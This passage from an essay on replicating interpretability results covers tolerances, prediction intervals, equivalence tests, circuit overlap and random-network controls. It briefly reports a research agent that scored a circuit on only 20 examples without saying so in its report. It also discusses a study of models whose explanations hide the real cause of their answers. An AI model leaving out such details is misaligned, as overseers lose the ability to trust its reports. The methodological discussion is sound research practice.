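Passing the rule with two seeds is weak evidence that the size of an effect is stable. If the effect typically varies between seeds by a factor of 1.5 in either direction (its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of log 1.5), two random seeds would pass about half the time.

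A third approach is to let the original authors set the tolerance. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers. The authors' tolerances allow for sampling and numerical differences between equally correct implementations, and an AI agent gets credit for a task only if every number falls within them. Authors usually know best which details of their procedure could change the result. In this benchmark, they were helping to test AI agents. Authors whose own finding is being tested have a reason to choose a wide tolerance, so someone else should review it before the repeat begins.

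Setting a tolerance also requires specifying what it applies to. For each of 100 machine-learning papers, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) recorded the experimental configuration, the metric, the reported value, the data it covers and the performance that counts as success before any agent started. One target, for example, is an accuracy of 79.42% on a named test set, with a named model and 16 training examples per class. Interpretability papers often leave out some of these details, so a repeat can fail because it measured something else.

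The rules give very different verdicts on the same pair of results. Suppose one team finds that ablating a head removes 0.40 of the logit difference, and a second team gets 0.30:

| Rule | Range allowed around 0.40 | Verdict on 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | 0.38 to 0.42 | Fail |
| Same sign, within a factor of 1.5 | 0.27 to 0.60 | Pass |
| Within 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.45 | Fail |
| Within 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Pass |

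The last two rows use numbers from social science but apply them to a different unit, since a share of the logit difference is not measured in standard deviations. None of these four rules accounts for how precisely either team measured the effect.

### When 5% is reasonable

A 5% tolerance suits a rerun on the same model and data, where little should change. When Kim repeated measurements with an intervention that did nothing, the loss changed by at most 0.0001. If a rerun differs from the original result by 5% or more, something in the code, software or settings probably differs too and is worth finding.

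A correctly run replication on new prompts will often miss a tight tolerance. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. At that level of variation, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean (0.5 ÷ √100), and the difference between two such averages on separate prompts has a standard error of about 7%. Two teams that made no mistakes would therefore get averages within 5% of each other only about half the time.

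The repeated acronym study had this problem. The research agent computed the circuit's score on only the first 20 examples and got 0.66, but did not mention the restriction in its report. The evaluation agent followed the written instructions, so it used the full dataset and got 0.72.

If the score is an ordinary correlation calculated over examples, 20 of them say very little about its true value. The usual method converts the correlation r to z, where errors are close to normal:

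z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.66 and n = 20, z is 0.793 and its standard error is 0.243. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.317 to 1.268, which converts back to correlations of about 0.31 to 0.85. The repeat's 0.72 is well inside that range. A researcher would need roughly 1,100 examples to estimate a correlation of 0.66 to within 5% of its value.

So the gap of 0.06 is not evidence that the circuit performs differently from how the research agent described it. The evaluation agent was still right to report a problem, because the undisclosed subset is a fault, and the human expert had missed it. A strict tolerance can be useful for flagging discrepancies in reruns, as long as nobody counts each one as a refuted finding.

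### A prediction interval for the size of an effect

A better tolerance for a magnitude claim depends on how much two sound experiments would be expected to differ. This is the purpose of a prediction interval. It gives the range in which the repeat should fall 95% of the time if both teams are measuring the same effect:

original effect ± 1.96 · √(SE_o² + SE_r² + 2τ²)

SE_o and SE_r are the standard errors of the original and the repeat, which cover chance differences from using a limited number of prompts. The last term covers differences in method. In it, τ is the standard deviation of the results that many competent teams would get if they all implemented the same written description and ran it on unlimited prompts. It counts twice because the original team and the repeat team each had to choose an implementation.

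Let the original 0.40 have a standard error of 0.05 and the repeat's 0.30 a standard error of 0.06. If the description leaves nothing open, τ is 0:

0.40 ± 1.96 · √(0.0025 + 0.0036) = 0.40 ± 0.15

The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.55, and 0.30 falls inside it. If equally defensible implementations vary with τ = 0.08, the calculation becomes:

0.40 ± 1.96 · √(0.0025 + 0.0036 + 0.0128) = 0.40 ± 0.27

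The interval now runs from 0.13 to 0.67. The implementation term is larger than the other two combined, so adding prompts would hardly narrow the range, but a fuller description of the method would help.

Someone has to estimate τ, preferably before the repeat. One way is to run several reasonable implementations on the same large set of prompts. If five of them gave 0.30, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.51, their standard deviation would be about 0.08. With only five results, though, the true τ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23, so it is more honest to report the verdict for more than one value of τ.

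τ should cover only choices that leave the question unchanged. In Miller and colleagues' work on the name circuit, some of the choices that moved the faithfulness score also changed what it measured. Such effects can be large. In Kim's results, disabling the first layer of the shared-weight model raised the loss for its state stream by 3.45 when the layer's contribution was set to zero and by 0.80 when it was set to its mean. If the original paper specified zero ablation, a repeat with mean ablation is a different experiment, and τ should not be used to reconcile their results. If the paper described the method only as "we ablated the layer", the reader should treat both results as possible and conclude that the paper made no precise claim about magnitude.

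The interval also has to match the type of repeat:

| Repeat | Variation to allow for |
|---|---|
| Rerun on the same prompts | Numerical noise only |
| Rerun on new prompts | Both standard errors |
| Reimplementation on new prompts | Both standard errors and τ |
| Extension to a new training seed | The above, plus variation between seeds |

If both teams use the same prompts, much of the sampling error is shared and cancels out, so the full formula would be too lenient. With a new seed, the formula is more likely to be too strict. Kim measured the loss on about 2 million tokens, so sampling error can explain little of the difference between 2.26 and 0.56, and an interval based on the standard errors alone would be far too narrow. Because seeds seem to change such effects by a multiple, it also makes sense to calculate the interval on the logarithms of the effects.

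### Why a wide interval is weak support

A repeat can fall inside the prediction interval because the original was right, or because the interval is so wide that almost any result would. Suppose the true effect is 0.20, half the reported effect. With τ = 0, a repeat with a standard error of 0.06 would land between 0.25 and 0.55 about 22% of the time. With τ = 0.08, it would land between 0.13 and 0.67 about 76% of the time, so the second test barely distinguishes the reported effect from one half as large.

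The formula also makes the test easier to pass when the repeat is less precise. If the second team used so few prompts that its standard error was 0.30, the interval with τ = 0 would run from −0.20 to 1.00, and a result of zero would count as successful.

An equivalence test avoids this by putting the burden of proof on agreement. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the claim. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference between the two results and declare agreement only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

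In the worked example with τ = 0, the difference is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.078, so the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23. The factor of 1.5 allows a margin of roughly 0.13 below 0.40. The interval extends past that margin, so the test does not establish agreement. The interval also includes zero, so the data do not establish a difference either, and the repeat was too imprecise to settle the question. With these standard errors, the second team could have passed only by getting almost exactly 0.40.

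This makes equivalence tests demanding, and most published interpretability effects probably aren't measured precisely enough to pass one with a narrow margin. But a modest claim allows a wide margin. A team that says only "this head accounts for a substantial part of the effect" might accept any value above 0.20 and can test for that directly. The margin should also reflect practical importance, as in Jacopin's tiers for steering, which use the final probability of a word.

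### What counts as the same place

A localization claim needs a definition of "the same place" before anyone can measure how close a repeat came. Trott argues that the only strictly necessary condition is that the components perform the same function, and that similarities in position, development or relation to other components strengthen the case. Each of these definitions gives a different tolerance for the previous-token heads in Pythia:

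| Definition | Possible tolerance | Result across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | The same head number | No reason to expect a match |
| Approximate position | The same layer or the next one | In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or 4 |
| Role | Attends strongly to the previous token | Such heads appeared at all four model sizes |
| Development | Forms between 512 and 2,000 training steps | A sharp rise around this window at all four sizes |

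These tolerances are illustrations, but they show that whether a claim replicates depends on how replication is defined. Some seeds of the smallest model would fail to replicate others if the standard were "the same layer". Models of different sizes broadly agree under the standard "forms between 512 and 2,000 steps", although the larger ones started slightly earlier.

Trott also correlated the growth of previous-token attention over training between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. A time window is a stricter test, since a head that formed at step 10,000 would clearly fall outside it.

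Within a single model, researchers can compare rankings of components. Kim found very different effect sizes with zero and mean ablation, but the layers of the state stream ranked in much the same order under both, with rank correlations of 0.89 or more. A claim such as "the first layer matters most" can therefore replicate under a different method even if the effect size changes greatly.

### Overlap compared with chance

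Researchers usually compare two versions of a circuit by counting the components they share, but some overlap will happen by chance. Two random sets of 26 heads, drawn from the 144 in GPT-2 small, share 26 × 26 ÷ 144 = 4.7 heads on average. They share nine or more about 2% of the time, so an overlap of nine would be decent evidence against pure chance.

This assumes that every head was equally likely to be chosen. If both teams searched only the last six layers, random sets drawn from those 72 heads would share 9.4 on average. Nine shared heads would then be no evidence that the teams agree on anything beyond which half of the model to search. For a fair comparison, the random sets should have the same number of heads in each layer as the real ones.

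A team that claims to have found the circuit should meet a higher standard than beating chance. The Jaccard index divides the number of components two lists share by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of 26 heads with nine in common score 9 ÷ 43 = 0.21. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average score is above 0.8 when the search is repeated on resampled data. Two lists of 26 heads would have to share at least 24 to score that high.

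Their own experiments mostly fell short. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on the name task, the year task and subject-verb agreement. The search methods were edge attribution patching and its variants. Averaged over models and tasks, the overlap between repeated searches was:

| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
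|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the original set, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts did more damage than collecting new ones. This may be partly because a resampled set contains many duplicates and only about 63% of the original prompts. The rows are also not fully comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

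Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two shared three connections, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Méloux and colleagues call the circuits almost disjoint, which is fair if each is supposed to be the circuit for the task. But three is still far more than chance would produce. Even if the model had only 10,000 connections, random sets of those sizes would share 0.03 on average.

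Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so their performance gives no reason to prefer either. The magnitude replicates here, but the location mostly does not. The team's results for the name task, where overlap fell as low as 0.071, are less informative because there is little reason to expect two bad circuits to match. Those circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs.

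Two teams can report circuits with low overlap and both be right, because a model may have two sets of components that can each produce the behavior, as Hochman and colleagues found for many facts. The second team can test this by ablating its own circuit, then the original one, then both together. If the behavior survives each separate ablation but not the joint one, both circuits may be correct.

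### Random networks as a control

High overlap can also mislead, since two teams can agree because their shared method always gives that answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found brain activity related to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A probe on the model's activations predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. The untrained model had learned nothing about films, but its activations still carried some information about which words were in the text.

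The paper also cites cases in which circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders and other causal methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, then checking whether the result for the trained network is clearly better. In its own tests on probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many other effects much smaller.

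Full randomization is the easiest comparison to beat. Randomizing only one block of layers, or using a partly trained version of the model, is a harder test of a localization claim. If a probe finds sentiment in layer 8 equally well after layers 5 to 8 are given random weights, the information probably came from earlier layers, and the trained weights of layer 8 don't explain the result. A replication that meets the overlap threshold on the trained model should also be required to fall below it on such a control.

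### Mechanism claims need predictions that rivals deny

A percentage can't describe how close a replication came to confirming a mechanism. If four of an explanation's five predictions succeed, the explanation isn't 80% right, because the fifth prediction may have been the only one that rival explanations didn't also make.

Take the invented claim that head 9.6 finds the right name, and the rival account that it copies whichever name comes second:

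| Start of the prompt, before "John gave a bottle of milk to" | Prediction if the head finds the right name | Prediction if it copies the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary went to the store." | Raises "Mary" | Raises "Mary" |
| "Mary and John went to the store." | Raises "Mary" | Raises "John" |

Only the second prompt can distinguish between them, and one well-measured result might be enough. A successful prediction supports an explanation more strongly when the result was unlikely under the rival. If a result has a 95% chance under the claim and a 90% chance under the rival, observing it favors the claim by a factor of only 1.06. If it has a 5% chance under the rival, the factor is 19. Stander and colleagues' interventions on permutation networks were only weak evidence for cosets because the results were also likely under a rival explanation.

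Researchers can only test the rival explanations they have thought of. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes error caused by limited data from cases in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More prompts and tighter tolerances reduce only the error caused by limited data. Researchers who claim a mechanism can therefore report which alternatives it outperformed, but a successful replication does not show that no others remain.

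### Fixing the test in advance

Eftekharizadeh (2026) gives an example of such a test in *What Would Falsify It?*, which examines whether a model explaining its answer uses the information that caused the answer or only constructs a plausible reason. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

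Eftekharizadeh looked for the expert's influence inside the model while it wrote the explanation, and paired each promising result with a rival account:

| Promising result | Rival account | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry much of the effect | These components matter for any text | On an independent set of questions, they missed the required lead over random components |
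| Activations from the answering stage change the explanation | Any foreign activations would | Activations from a prompt naming a different option had almost the same effect (0.189 against 0.194) |
| Changing a direction that encodes the expert's choice affects the output | The fitting procedure produces such directions by itself | In the model with the largest effect, a direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61–76% of the effect |

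The last control was stricter than the usual one. A random direction with similar geometry had a clearly smaller effect than the real one, so a researcher who ran only that control would have reported a success. Eftekharizadeh's rule, fixed beforehand, required the scrambled direction to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its 95% interval. The percentage in this rule limits how much of the effect a rival explanation can account for, rather than measuring how closely two numbers agree.

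The first row also illustrates the risk of selection. The top-ranked components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones on one set of questions, but only 1.85 times on an independent set, short of the 2.0 that the rule required. The lower ratio could still reflect a real effect. But the rule also required the effect to be at least twice its spread, and it was only 0.57 times its spread, so the measurement was too noisy to support a claim.

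Selection bias would produce a drop like this, although chance could also explain it. Suppose a model has 476 components, the number in one of the study's tests, and none has any real effect, so every measured effect is noise. If a researcher picks the 24 largest effects, their average will be about two standard deviations above zero on the data used to pick them. On fresh data, the expected average for those components is zero. The first average can look like a discovery even though the researcher made no mistake in measuring. A repeat that selects and tests components on the same data will produce the same false result, and may even find an effect of similar size.

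A researcher who can revise a method after every failure could keep going until one version passed. To prevent this, Eftekharizadeh split the questions into three sets, one to develop the tests, one to choose settings such as the layer, and one to run the final analysis once. Eftekharizadeh could revise the method after a failure during development, but not after a failure in the final analysis.

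After a control failed, the mechanism claim was judged only "not established", because the expert might have had its influence in a way that the study did not test. A failed replication of most mechanism claims should also lead to no stronger verdict than that, unless its result directly contradicts a prediction made in the original study.

When a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the fixed criterion on one measure, Eftekharizadeh reported a pass and did not tighten the criterion afterwards, but gave two reasons for doubt. The real and scrambled directions had changed the activations by different amounts. Switching the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the effect could reflect either change. A repeat that varied the named option and the agreement separately would be more useful than another pass on the same test.
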